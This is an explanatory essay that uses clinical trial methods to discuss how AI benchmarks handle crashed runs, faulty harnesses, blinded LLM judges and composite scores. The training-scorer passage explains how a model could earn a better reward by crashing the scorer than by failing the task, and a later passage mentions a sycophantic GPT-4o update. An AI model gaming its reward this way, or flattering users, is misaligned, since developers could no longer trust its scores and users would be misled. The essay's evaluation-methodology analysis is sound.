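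The alternative is to compare people who took the treatment with people who didn't. The Coronary Drug Project, a trial in heart attack survivors, shows that this comparison can be badly misleading. The table gives the share of patients who died within five years.

| Patients | Clofibrate | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Took at least 80% of their medication | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| Took less | 24.6% | 28.2% |
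| Everyone | 18.2% | 19.4% |

Patients who took clofibrate faithfully had a 39% lower risk of death than those who didn't, but this doesn't show that the drug worked, because the difference was 46% among patients given placebo. People who take their pills evidently differ from people who don't in other ways that affect survival, and adjusting for 40 characteristics measured at the start barely changed the gap. Newer statistical methods can do better, but they still depend on measuring the right characteristics.

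Intention-to-treat analysis includes patients who were assigned to a drug but never took it. The drug can't help or harm them, so including them makes both its benefits and its harms look smaller. In a safety analysis, this can hide a real danger. Patients may also reasonably want to know what will happen if they do take the drug.

AI evaluations lose cases too, especially when they test agents, models that carry out a task in many steps using software tools. A run may end early because a server fails, the agent runs out of time or the model refuses. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating AI systems. None reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score, and most dropped those runs without showing how many there were.

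Whether missing answers count as failures can change a comparison. Masters and colleagues looked at two systems built on the same model and tested on 500 software bugs. One submitted no fix for 50 of the bugs and the other for 4. The system with 50 missing fixes scored 15.6 percentage points lower than the other when missing fixes counted as failures, and 13.3 points lower when they were left out.

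*Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench, filters out about 27% of runs as infrastructure errors before analysing failures. If an agent passed 60% of its remaining runs, its pass rate over all runs could be anywhere from 44% to 71%, depending on how the filtered runs would have ended. Filtering does little harm when faults are random. But an agent that works for longer is more likely to encounter a server failure, and one that uses a lot of memory may cause a crash.

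Temple thought that removing ineligible patients did little damage if the staff were blinded and the patient had not yet had an event. Similarly, developers can safely replace a run that crashed before the agent did anything. A later crash is more suspect. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, attributes timeouts and memory exhaustion to the agent. Its rules for which runs count do not depend on scores. Its main results use 768 runs, and it lists the reasons another 414 were not scored, including 215 in which the connection to the model failed.

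Benchmark designers disagree about how to handle unscored runs. *Async-RBench* (2026) repeats a run under identical conditions if it was faulty, but not because it scored low, and never counts a missing score as zero. One analysis in *From Evidence to Action* (2026) is closer to intention-to-treat because it includes every planned run and counts unscored ones as unsuccessful. This prevents researchers from dropping inconvenient runs, but random server faults then dilute real differences, as patients who don't receive their assigned treatment do in a trial. The choice hardly matters when few runs are unscored, as in the additional experiments in *From Evidence to Action*, which scored 2,062 of 2,073 runs.

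The cautious way to score a crash is different in a test of harmful behaviour. Counting a crash as a failure makes an agent look less capable, but counting it as "no harmful action" makes the agent look safer. *From Evidence to Action* avoids inflating safety in this way by not treating unscored runs as refusals. Genuine refusals should count as the model's own behaviour. They make up many of the remaining errors in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and excluding them would be like excluding patients who stopped taking a drug because of its side effects.

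Dropped cases are more dangerous in training. Masters and colleagues report that when the scorer, the program that calculates rewards, crashes, one training library gives the attempt a reward of zero and another treats the reward as missing. Suppose a model makes four attempts, of which one passes, two fail and one crashes the scorer. If the crash earns zero, training discourages it along with the two failures. If the attempt is dropped because its reward is missing, training discourages only the two failures, so the model does better by crashing the scorer than by failing the task. The first library's rule removes that advantage but sometimes penalizes a good attempt for a server fault.

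### Judging blind

Temple concluded from the Anturane trial that analyses by cause of death are "treacherous", and out of the question if the judges know who took the drug. Blinded judges still make mistakes, but they are about equally likely to err in either direction for both groups, so borderline cases add noise without favouring the drug.

In the clofibrate trial, staff classified electrocardiograms without knowing which group each man was in, and two doctors in Geneva who had no part in the daily running of the trial reviewed possible heart attacks. Laboratory staff also tested blood to see whether the treated men were taking their capsules. The investigators mixed in samples from a random 10% of the control groups and numbered them all in a single list, so that the laboratory staff could not tell which samples came from which group.

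In AI evaluation, the closest equivalent to assigning a cause of death is deciding whether the model or the test harness caused a failure. The harness is the software that runs the tasks and scores the results, and it is often at fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Developers therefore have good reason to question failures, but less incentive to check successes as carefully.

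Faulty harnesses can also raise scores. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) audited a benchmark whose scoring program altered the environment it was grading and didn't restore it, which raised the recorded success rate from 65.5% to 94.3%. Correcting the fault lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points and changed the ranking of the top agents. Developers who investigate only their own model's failures would miss a fault like this. They could check a random sample of successes and failures from every system, with the systems' names removed.

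Removing names may not be enough to blind a language model acting as judge, since it can favour writing that resembles its own. Trials have a similar problem when a side effect reveals who is taking the drug. Temple suggests having one person ask about side effects and another carry out the tests.

An attempt's outcome may also need to be hidden from the judge. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write regression tests, which are small programs that fail while a bug is present and pass once it is fixed. The agents worked on code with unfixed bugs. Running a submitted test on that code gave a visible verdict, such as that the test ran and failed. A good test must fail on the buggy code, but failing is far from enough to make a test good, because it can fail for reasons unrelated to the bug.

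The researchers therefore used a sealed endpoint, an outcome that depends on material neither the agent nor the judge ever sees. Here the material was the real fix. A submission met the endpoint only if it satisfied three conditions:

- It failed on the original code and passed after the fix.
- It gave the same result when the researchers repeated the check.
- It still failed after an unrelated change to the code.

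Of 1,255 attempts, 722 produced a test that ran and failed on the buggy code, but only 208 met the sealed endpoint.

A language model then rated the quality of each agent's work. Yan and colleagues measured the model's accuracy by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.728 with only the record of the agent's work and 0.831 with the visible verdict added, a rise of 0.103 (95% CI 0.061 to 0.149). Adding the real fix instead made little difference.

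The judge had become better at predicting the endpoint, but mostly by repeating information the developers already had. When the researchers added its ratings to the visible verdict and the cost of each run, the AUC rose by 0.050 if the judge had not seen the verdict and by 0.056 if it had. Treating 0.831 as a measure of how well the judge assesses an agent's work would therefore count the verdict twice. Similarly, a second reviewer who knows the first reviewer's diagnosis provides little independent confirmation of it.

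The effect may differ in size in other settings, because all the tasks involved Python code and two repositories supplied 91% of the successes. The study also excluded nine attempts as "executor failures" because they exceeded the model's context limit, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. A stricter rule might have counted these as failures by the agents, though nine attempts are too few to matter much.

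### Who sees results during a trial

Oliver and colleagues kept the accumulating results from the doctors running the clofibrate trial so that their attitudes would not change. Only the statisticians and an epidemiologist chosen for the purpose could see them. During the study they developed rules for when to tell the principal investigators:

| Finding | Evidence needed to release the results |
|---|---|
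| The drug worsened the main endpoints | P below 0.10 |
| The drug had an important side effect that the investigators could not usefully discuss without the main results | P below 0.10 |
| The drug improved the main endpoints | P below 0.01 |
| The trial could no longer show a benefit | No realistic prospect of P below 0.01 |

Showing harm therefore took weaker evidence than showing benefit. This makes sense for a preventive drug in healthy people, who would gain little from it but could lose a lot if it harmed them. CAST, where the threshold for harm was only advisory, did roughly the opposite.

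The Anturane investigators took an unplanned look at their results in 1977 and found 48.5% fewer cardiac deaths on the drug, with a p-value of 0.018. They published this in February 1978, five months before the trial ended. Under the clofibrate rules, the evidence would have been too weak to release even to the investigators.

An AI company could use similar thresholds when it releases a change gradually. In the customer support example from the previous section, an A/B test measures the change in the resolution rate with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Under the clofibrate thresholds, the team would withdraw a change after a measured fall of about 0.5 points, but give it to everyone only after a measured rise of about 0.8 points. If the team looked at the results once, it would withdraw a change that had no effect about one time in 20. Checking every day would make these false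 alarms more frequent, and the clofibrate trial used a sequential statistical scheme to allow for repeated looks. False alarms do less harm in software, because a team can restore the old version and test again, whereas a stopped trial is hard to restart.

Thresholds are of little use if the people applying them want a particular answer. Large trials often assign this task to a committee with no part in running the trial, like the one that recommended ending ACCORD's intensive regimen. Expert testers felt that the sycophantic GPT-4o update was slightly off, but OpenAI, which had built it, still decided whether to release it.

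## All-cause mortality: why it was adopted and what it costs

Investigators who count every death don't have to decide what caused each one. They also count deaths that nobody expected the treatment to cause. This became important in the 1970s and 1980s, when drugs that lowered cholesterol prevented heart attacks but did not seem to make people live longer.

### Clofibrate

The clofibrate trial enrolled 15,745 healthy men in Edinburgh, Budapest and Prague. The previous section describes its blinding and stopping rules. The investigators randomised men in the top third for cholesterol to clofibrate or placebo and followed them for an average of 5.3 years. Clofibrate lowered cholesterol by about 9%, less than the 15% the investigators had hoped for. The table gives the results from *A co-operative trial in the primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease*. It counts deaths that occurred during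 the trial or within a year of a man leaving it.

| Outcome | Clofibrate (5,331 men) | Placebo (5,296 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fatal heart attack | 131 | 174 |
| Death from coronary heart disease | 54 | 48 |
| Death from other vascular disease | 14 | 14 |
| Death from accident or violence | 17 | 18 |
| Death from any other cause | 77 | 47 |
| Death from any cause | 162 | 127 |

The drug cut non-fatal heart attacks by 25%, and fatal and non-fatal attacks together by 20%, about what the investigators would have predicted from the fall in cholesterol. But it did not reduce fatal attacks, and deaths from causes other than vascular disease and accidents rose from 47 to 77. For every 1,000 men treated, there were about 8 fewer non-fatal heart attacks and 6 more deaths.

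Cancer accounted for 58 deaths on clofibrate and 42 on placebo. Diseases of the liver, gall bladder and intestines, including cancers of these organs, accounted for 19 deaths on clofibrate and 7 on placebo. The investigators suspected that the placebo group had unusually few deaths by chance. A third group of men, who had low cholesterol and also took a placebo, died of causes other than heart disease almost as often as the clofibrate group after adjustment for age. This comparison is weaker than the main one because men were not randomly assigned to the third group. The investigators still advised against using clofibrate for prevention in the general population, partly because it caused gallstones.

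*W.H.O. cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease using clofibrate* (1980) extended the average follow-up to 9.6 years. The clofibrate group had 25% more deaths than the placebo group, and the excess appeared in all three cities. No single disease explained the excess. It also did not depend on how far the men's cholesterol had fallen or how long they had taken the drug, which is some evidence against slow poisoning. The investigators considered three possible explanations, which were a long-term toxic effect, a consequence of reducing the body's cholesterol and, as a remote possibility, chance.

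Oliver, Heady and colleagues (1984), in *WHO cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease with clofibrate*, extended the follow-up to 13.2 years. There were 877 new deaths across all three groups, with 9 fewer in the clofibrate group than in the high-cholesterol placebo group. The overall excess therefore shrank from 79 deaths to 70, or 11%. Either the harm had worn off or part of the early excess was due to chance.

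### Was lowering cholesterol dangerous?

Other trials made doctors wonder whether the problem was clofibrate or low cholesterol itself. *Lowering cholesterol concentrations and mortality* (Muldoon, Manuck and Matthews, 1990) pooled six trials of drugs or diets in 24,847 men, most of whom had no known heart disease. Treatment lasted 4.8 years on average. Coronary deaths tended to be lower in the treated groups (p = 0.06), but total deaths were not, and deaths from accidents, suicide and violence were significantly higher (p = 0.004).

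Davey Smith and Pekkanen (1992), in *Should there be a moratorium on the use of cholesterol lowering drugs?*, list the deaths in each trial. Adding up the same six gives these totals, for treated and control groups of nearly equal size:

| Cause of death | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 171 | 203 |
| Accident, suicide or violence | 66 | 37 |
| Any other cause | 353 | 317 |
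| All causes | 590 | 557 |

The clofibrate trial had 41 more deaths in its treated group than in its control group, which is more than the total difference of 33 across all six trials. In the other five trials combined, deaths were almost equal, with 462 in the treated groups and 470 in the control groups. But clofibrate explains little of the excess in violent deaths, since only 3 of those 29 extra deaths came from its trial.

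Davey Smith and Pekkanen suspected that the drugs, more than low cholesterol, were raising deaths from other causes. They added a Finnish diet trial and some newer drug results, then analysed diets and drugs separately. Both lowered the odds of coronary death by a little under 30%. The odds of death from other causes rose by 59% in the drug trials (95% CI 26% to 100%) and by 7% in the diet trials (95% CI 8% lower to 25% higher). They proposed that doctors withhold cholesterol drugs, except from patients with severe inherited high cholesterol, until there were results from trials large enough to detect a change in total mortality.

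One of those trials was the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study, or 4S, which tested a statin in people who already had coronary disease. Its investigators made death from any cause the primary endpoint because no trial had convincingly shown that lowering cholesterol prolonged life. They planned to continue until 440 patients had died, which would give 95% power to detect a 30% fall in mortality. Their 1994 report, *Randomised trial of cholesterol lowering in 4444 patients with coronary heart disease*, gives these results after a median of 5.4 years:

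| Cause of death | Simvastatin (2,221 patients) | Placebo (2,223 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 111 | 189 |
| Other cardiovascular disease | 25 | 18 |
| Causes outside the heart and blood vessels | 46 | 49 |
| Any cause | 182 | 256 |

In 4S, the relative risk of death was 0.70 (95% CI 0.58 to 0.85). The feared rise in non-cardiovascular deaths did not appear, and the two groups had 7 and 6 violent deaths. With only 95 non-cardiovascular deaths, however, 4S alone could not rule out an increase of up to about 40%. Later statin trials, which were much larger in total, also found no increase in non-vascular deaths over about five years of treatment.

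Counting deaths from all causes had revealed a real problem with clofibrate, but it later helped to create a false alarm about lowering cholesterol. The six pooled trials had 1,147 deaths, so chance alone would typically shift the difference between the groups by about 34 deaths, roughly as many as the coronary deaths that treatment seemed to prevent. Variation that large could easily hide a real benefit. When total deaths didn't fall, researchers looked for an explanation among the other causes of death, and a search through several causes is likely to find one that has risen by chance.

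### The argument for counting every death

The case for making all-cause mortality the main endpoint has four premises:

1. Death is certain, so nobody can dispute whether it happened.
2. Nobody has to decide what caused it.
3. The total includes every fatal side effect, even one that nobody suspected.
4. Death matters to patients in itself and is not a stand-in for something else.

Death is unambiguous, so the endpoint is easy to measure. The 4S investigators established whether every one of their 4,444 patients was alive at the end. They still had to choose a period over which to count deaths, and different periods can give very different but equally correct results. In another trial, clofibrate raised total deaths by 44% during treatment, by 27% when the count included the year after men left the trial, and by 11% over 13 years.

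Counting deaths from any cause avoids having to judge what caused each one. This is most valuable where doctors know who received the treatment, as in screening trials, or where causes of death are classified unreliably, as in the Anturane trial. It is less valuable in a properly blinded trial, where classification errors don't favour either group.

*Outcome measures in clinical trials of treatments for acute severe haemorrhage* (Brenner, Arribas and colleagues, 2018) suggests counting deaths within 48 hours in unblinded trials of patients who are bleeding heavily, since most deaths from bleeding happen by then. This requires only the time of death. The paper tested the idea with data on tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood clots hold, in patients treated within three hours of injury or childbirth. The relative risk was 0.72 for death from bleeding, 0.81 for death within 48 hours and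 0.86 for death from any cause, so the 48-hour count kept more of the effect than the all-cause count did.

All-cause mortality includes deaths from every side effect, but it can still fail to reveal a fatal one. In a trial of tranexamic acid in about 20,000 injured patients, 3,076 died, 81 of them from blood clots. Suppose a drug doubled the deaths from clots in a trial like this, from 40 in the control group to 80 in the treated group. Chance typically shifts the difference in total deaths between the groups by about 55, so the 40 extra deaths would be hard to distinguish from chance. If deaths from clots were counted separately, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

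If the same drug also prevented 100 deaths from bleeding, the total would show a benefit of 60 and hide the harm. The drug would still be worth giving to patients like those in the trial. But someone with a high risk of clots and a low risk of bleeding might be better off without it, and a doctor couldn't tell this from the total. Brenner and colleagues see a similar problem with timing. Tranexamic acid seems to do no good, and possibly some harm, when patients receive it more than three hours after bleeding starts. This pattern is clear in deaths from bleeding but hard to see in deaths from any cause.

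Patients care about survival for its own sake, but they also care about what a death count leaves out. In the clofibrate trial, 59 men on the drug had their gall bladders removed because of gallstones, compared with 24 on placebo. Only three of the 59 died around the time of the operation, so nearly all of this harm is missing from the mortality figures. A drug that left people disabled by strokes without killing them would also look harmless by this measure. And a patient whose death is postponed by four years, but who still dies within the trial, counts the same as one who gained nothing, unless the analysis accounts for when deaths occur.

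The four premises are therefore mostly true, but they do not show that every trial should make all-cause mortality its primary endpoint. The choice also depends on what share of all deaths the treatment can affect.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose 10% of the people in a screening trial will die during follow-up, and one cancer causes 3% of those deaths. Without screening, 0.3% of people die of the cancer. If screening prevents a fifth of these deaths and changes nothing else, cancer deaths fall from 0.3% to 0.24% and total deaths from 10% to 9.94%.

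The difference is 6 deaths per 10,000 people whether investigators count only cancer deaths or all deaths. But it is harder to detect among about 1,000 deaths per 10,000 from all causes than among about 30 from cancer. For 80% power, investigators need about 117,000 people in each group if they count only cancer deaths and about 3.9 million, 33 times as many, if they count all deaths.

In general, the number of people needed is proportional to

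chance variation ÷ (difference)²,

where the chance variation is the variance of the death count. When deaths are fairly rare, this variance is proportional to the number of deaths. If the target disease causes a fraction f of all deaths, counting everything multiplies the variance by about 1/f and leaves the difference unchanged. The trial therefore needs about 1/f times as many people.

When bleeding causes half of the deaths, a trial that counts every death needs twice as many patients as one that counts only bleeding deaths. Brenner and colleagues give a higher figure, four times as many patients, but four is the multiple for the number of deaths the trial must record (1/f², where f is the fraction of deaths caused by bleeding). Patients are twice as likely to contribute a death when every death counts, so doubling the number of patients yields four times as many deaths.

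The next table applies the rule to 4S and several cancers. The cancer figures come from *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Lei, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

| Target disease | Share of deaths in the control group | Fall in all deaths if target deaths fall by 20% | People needed, compared with counting target deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, in 4S | 74% | 14.8% | 1.4 times |
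| Lung cancer, in smokers and former smokers | 25.6% | 5.1% | 4 times |
| Breast cancer | 8.2% | 1.6% | 12 times |
| Prostate cancer | 4.0% | 0.8% | 25 times |
| Colorectal cancer | 3.5% | 0.7% | 29 times |

All-cause mortality suited 4S because most deaths in the trial were from the disease that the drug treated. Even so, it couldn't show whether simvastatin helped the trial's 827 women live longer, because only 52 of them died, 27 on the drug and 25 on placebo. The drug did cut their major coronary events by about a third.

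Dilution also makes results harder to transfer from one group of patients to another. In the injury trial, bleeding caused 60% of deaths after stabbings, shootings and other penetrating injuries but only 25% after blunt ones. If tranexamic acid reduces deaths from bleeding by 28% in both groups and affects no other deaths, it will reduce all deaths by 17% after penetrating injuries and by 7% after blunt ones. A doctor who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that the drug works better against bleeding from penetrating injuries.

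The 1/f rule underestimates how many people a long trial needs, because people saved from one disease can die of another before the trial ends. Heijnsdijk, Csanádi and colleagues simulated this effect in *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials* (2019). After 15 years of lung screening, there were 14 fewer lung cancer deaths per 1,000 people but only 10 fewer deaths in total. The smaller difference roughly doubles the number of people needed, on top of the increase from dilution.

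They found these minimum numbers of people per group for a significant result:

| Cancer | Counting deaths from the cancer | Counting all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Breast | 6,000 | More than 300,000 |
| Colorectal | 8,000 | 600,000 |

At these sizes the expected result only just reaches significance, so a real trial would miss the effect about half the time. With 40,000 people per group, the simulated lung trial could show a fall in all deaths only between 11 and 13 years of follow-up. The difference later disappeared because everybody eventually dies. By the end of the simulation both groups had the same number of deaths, although screening had lengthened people's lives by an average of 71 days.

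### The dispute over cancer screening

People who want screening trials judged by all-cause mortality start from the attribution biases that William Black and colleagues described in 2002. One is that a count of cancer deaths can miss deaths caused by screening itself, such as those from a perforated bowel. If fewer people die of the cancer but just as many die overall, screening may have replaced some deaths with others.

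Bretthauer, Wieszczy and colleagues (2023) tested this view in *Estimated Lifetime Gained With Cancer Screening Tests*, using 18 trials with 2.1 million people. They concluded that the evidence does not support the claim that common screening tests save lives, except possibly for sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel. With sigmoidoscopy, the relative risk of death from any cause was 0.98 (95% CI 0.95 to 1.00), which they converted into 110 extra days of life. The relative risk was 1.00 for both mammography (95% CI 0.95 to 1.04) and stool tests every two years (95% CI 0.99 to 1.01).

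The conversion into days is doubtful. Bretthauer and colleagues multiplied the 2% relative fall in deaths by the 15 years of follow-up to get 110 days. But about 85% of people were still alive after 15 years with or without screening, so they could not have gained any time within the trial. If the prevented deaths were spread evenly over the period, the average gain within it would be about 8 days. Heijnsdijk and colleagues' simulation of sigmoidoscopy gives 15 days over a whole lifetime.

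The relative risks don't depend on that conversion, but they are too imprecise to settle the question. If mammography prevented a fifth of breast cancer deaths and did no fatal harm, total deaths would fall by about 1.6%. The confidence interval, from a 5% fall to a 4% rise, includes both that result and no effect. The interval for stool tests also includes both no effect and the expected 0.7% fall. Bretthauer and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no screening trial designed with enough power to show an effect on all-cause mortality. They object to promoting screening as a way to live longer, but they do not want to abandon it.

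The 2026 review *The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults* shows how uninformative all-cause mortality can be. It reports 2.4 more deaths from any cause per 1,000 men invited to screening, with an interval from 4.7 fewer to 11.9 more. Prostate cancer caused only about 4% of the deaths in such trials.

Heijnsdijk and colleagues consider it unrealistic to require screening trials to show a fall in all-cause mortality, but they want investigators to monitor deaths from other causes. Peter Sasieni, who had questioned the requirement with Nicholas Wald in 2017, helped Lei and colleagues carry out such a check. They reasoned that if screening reduces deaths from the target cancer but does not extend life, it must increase deaths from other causes by enough to cancel the benefit, so they counted these "off-target" deaths separately.

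An analysis of 17 of the trials that Bretthauer and colleagues had reviewed, with 1.3 million people, compared deaths from causes other than the target cancer with and without screening. The rate ratio was 1.00 (95% CI 1.00 to 1.01). More precisely, the rate was 0.2% higher with screening, with an interval from 0.5% lower to 0.9% higher. The analysis concluded that where screening reduces deaths from the target cancer, one can infer with reasonable confidence that it saves lives.

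This is good evidence against a large hidden harm, but it is less decisive for some cancers than for others. A 0.9% rise in off-target deaths would cancel the 0.7% or 0.8% fall in total deaths expected from colorectal or prostate screening. It would not cancel the expected gains from breast or lung screening, provided that the same figure applies to every kind of screening. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, since radiotherapy for breast cancer and surgery for bowel cancer cause different harms. *Is there excess mortality in women screened with mammography* (Erpeldinger, Fayolle and colleagues, 2013), an earlier analysis of mammography alone, found an odds ratio of 1.00 for deaths from other causes, but with an interval that included a 3% rise.

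Lung cancer screening shows the disagreement most clearly. In the largest lung trial that both groups analysed, 160 people in the screened group and 210 in the control group died of lung cancer, but total deaths were 868 and 860. The screened group had 58 more deaths from other causes, which could reflect harm, misattribution or chance. The US National Lung Screening Trial had about four times as many participants and compared CT scans with chest X-rays. It found 20% fewer lung cancer deaths and 7% fewer deaths overall (95% CI 1% to 14%) in the CT group. Heijnsdijk and colleagues describe it as the only trial of screening for a single cancer to show a significant fall in all-cause mortality.

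Separate counts also help when the cause of death is uncertain. If a doctor records a death after cancer surgery as heart disease, the cancer count omits it, but the off-target count includes it. Such an error exaggerates both the benefit and the harm of screening, so readers who see both counts are less likely to be misled.

Splitting the total does not remove the noise, however. In colorectal trials, about 97% of deaths are off-target, so the off-target count is nearly as noisy as the total. A judgement about plausibility strengthens Lei and colleagues' inference. In a screened group with 3,000 deaths, screening would have to cause about 21 deaths to cancel a 0.7% benefit. Investigators could look directly for fatal perforations and surgical complications, and people who think such deaths are rare will find the separate counts persuasive. People who worry about suicides or heart attacks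 following a diagnosis, which are harder to trace, have more reason to ask for a fall in the total.

### Survival as a check for harm

All-cause mortality can be useful even when it is too insensitive to be the primary endpoint. Cancer trials often measure tumour shrinkage or progression-free survival first, and investigators can then check that patients on the new drug are not dying sooner. This in effect makes survival a guardrail metric, which a treatment need not improve but must not worsen by more than a stated margin.

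PI3K inhibitors, a class of drugs for slow-growing blood cancers, are a well-known reason for checking all-cause mortality. They block an enzyme that helps the cancer cells grow, and in trials they shrank tumours or delayed progression. Longer follow-up raised concerns that patients taking some of them were dying sooner than those in the control groups, partly because of infections and other toxic effects. The danger was hard to see in the early results because patients with these cancers often live for years, so few had died by then.

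FDA's *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025) describes drug programmes in which treatments acted against tumours but their toxicity outweighed the benefit, and patients' survival was worse. The FDA used to look at survival descriptively in such trials, without a formal plan. It now recommends that companies design every randomised cancer trial to assess overall survival and specify in advance how they will look for harm. It still prefers survival as the primary endpoint where feasible, as in metastatic pancreatic cancer, which usually kills quickly.

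Several of its recommendations keep the comparison between the groups informative:

- Companies should follow patients until the end of the controlled period, even if they stop the drug or start another treatment.
- They should limit crossover, in which control patients receive the new drug once their cancer progresses, because it makes the difference in survival hard to interpret.
- They should schedule interim analyses by the number of deaths, not by the calendar, and early enough to protect patients from a harmful drug.
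- An independent committee should see those interim results, while the staff running the trial should not.

The FDA also asks companies to consider how many deaths they need for a useful answer. To show why, the following table gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio. It assumes two groups of equal size with equal numbers of deaths, so the drug appears to have no effect on survival.

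| Deaths in the trial | Increase in the death rate that the trial cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 50 | 74% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 200 | 32% |
| 400 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 13% |

A company that reports no sign of harm after 50 deaths has therefore shown very little. To rule out a 20% increase in deaths, it would need about 460 deaths, slightly more than in 4S. Trials in slow-growing cancers may take many years to reach that number, and ruling out a smaller increase would take even longer. Regulators then have to decide how large a possible increase in deaths they will accept to make a promising drug available sooner.

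The guidance is a non-binding draft, and was still listed as one on FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents*, whose latest entry dates from May 2026. BioSpace's *FDA Looks To Raise Survival Bar for Cancer Drug Approvals* notes that the draft came after Vinay Prasad, who had argued for giving overall survival priority, returned to the agency. Comments were due by 20 October 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA draft recommends overall survival data collection for all cancer trials*. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the main US drug industry association asked for more examples of trials where survival is not a feasible endpoint and for more methods of assessing survival.

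OncoDaily's *Draft Guidance on Overall Survival Assessment in Oncology Trials* quotes Bishal Gyawali, a professor at Queen's University, who welcomed the emphasis on survival but asked whether the FDA meant it as a measure of safety or of benefit. The difference matters a lot to patients, because a drug that doesn't help anybody live longer can still pass a safety check, either because survival is no worse or because the trial was too small to show that it is worse.

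## Composite endpoints and scores built from many measures

A composite endpoint is one outcome built from several kinds of event. If it combines death, heart attack and stroke, a patient reaches it as soon as any of the three happens. Cardiologists often use composites because deaths alone are too rare to test most new heart treatments. AI developers also merge many measures into a single score and face some of the same problems.

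### Why trials combine events

Better treatment of heart attacks has made later trials harder to run. According to *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* (Dayan, Grant and colleagues, 2024), about 13% of patients with a severe type of heart attack died in hospital in 1986, and a trial needed about 3,000 patients for 90% power to detect a 30% cut in deaths. By 1993 only 6.3% of patients died, and the same trial needed about 6,300. To detect a more realistic cut of 10%, it needed about 63,000.

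Suppose another 6.7% of patients survive but have a second heart attack or a stroke. Then 13% of patients die or have one of these two events, so a trial that uses all three as a composite endpoint again needs only about 3,000 patients if the drug reduces each by 30%. A composite also replaces three statistical tests with one, so a useless drug doesn't get extra chances to appear effective by luck.

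A composite endpoint reduces the required sample size less when the same patients have several of the events, because a patient who has a heart attack and then dies still counts only once. Marsal, Urreta-Barallobre and colleagues (2022), in *Sample size requirement in trials that use the composite endpoint*, reviewed 63 cardiovascular trials but could get data on this overlap for only five. A typical trial counting deaths and heart attacks would need between 12,259 and 14,602 patients, depending on which of the five trials' overlap data they used.

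### Why death has to be included

If investigators count only non-fatal heart attacks, a lethal drug can appear to protect people, because patients it kills can no longer have one. Statisticians call death a competing risk, meaning an event that prevents the event of interest from happening.

A hypothetical drug kills the 200 frailest of 1,000 patients in the first week and has no other effect. Of those 200, 30% would have had a non-fatal heart attack over the next year, compared with 5% of the other 800.

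| Result after one year | Drug (1,000 patients) | Placebo (1,000 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 200 | 0 |
| Non-fatal heart attacks | 40 | 100 |
| Heart attacks per 100 patients alive after the first week | 5 | 10 |
| Deaths and heart attacks together | 240 | 100 |

The drug seems to prevent 60% of heart attacks. Counting heart attacks per survivor is still misleading, because the survivors on the drug are healthier than those on placebo. Only the last row, which includes the deaths, leads to the right conclusion.

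Many composites include only cardiovascular deaths, as they did in 35 of the 63 trials that Marsal and colleagues reviewed. Deaths from other causes, like the extra deaths in the clofibrate trial, then don't count toward the endpoint but are still a competing risk.

Competing deaths can also distort estimates of how common an event is. In an example from Dayan and colleagues, 21 of 100 patients die of cardiovascular disease within five years and 40 die of something else. The usual method of survival analysis treats those 40 as if they had left the trial, which amounts to assuming they could still have died of cardiovascular disease at the same rate as everyone else. It therefore estimates the risk of cardiovascular death at 29% instead of 21%. Dayan and colleagues prefer to include relevant competing events in the composite and to report every component separately.

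### When minor events decide the result

A composite normally gives each event equal weight, so the most frequent events, which are often the least serious, have the most influence. *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials* (Ferreira-González, Busse and colleagues, 2007) examined 114 trials published in 2002 and 2003. Eleven doctors, rather than patients, sorted the events into five levels of importance to patients.

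| Importance | Example | Median share of control patients affected | Average fall in risk with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | Death | 3.3 to 3.7% | 8% |
| Critical | Large heart attack | 3.3 to 3.7% | 7% |
| Major | Other non-fatal heart attack | 3.3 to 3.7% | 15% |
| Moderate | Hospital admission for chest pain | 12.3% | 25% |
| Minor | Chest pain without admission | 8.0% | 33% |

In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group and a composite endpoint of death and moderate events, typical figures from the table give the control group 35 deaths and 123 moderate events. Treatment prevents about 3 deaths and 31 moderate events, so the composite falls by about 21%. If the treatment instead raised deaths from 35 to 42 but still prevented 31 moderate events, the composite would still fall by about 15%.

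Marsal and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer trials. Treatment reduced the most frequent component, revascularisation (a procedure to open or bypass a blocked artery), by 25%, while deaths from any cause fell by 12%. Dilution by unrelated deaths doesn't seem to explain the gap, since cardiovascular deaths fell by only 10%. A doctor decides whether a patient needs revascularisation, so in an unblinded trial the decision may depend on which treatment the patient received.

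The EXCEL trial compared stents with bypass surgery for narrowing of the left main coronary artery. Its composite endpoint of death, stroke and heart attack obscured a possible harm. After five years, the groups did not differ significantly on the composite, but the odds of death were 38% higher with stents (95% CI 3% to 85%).

Readers can easily miss such differences. *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials*, a systematic review, examined 16 trials with a statistically significant result for the composite outcome. In 11 of them, the abstract's conclusion wrongly implied that the effect extended to the most important component.

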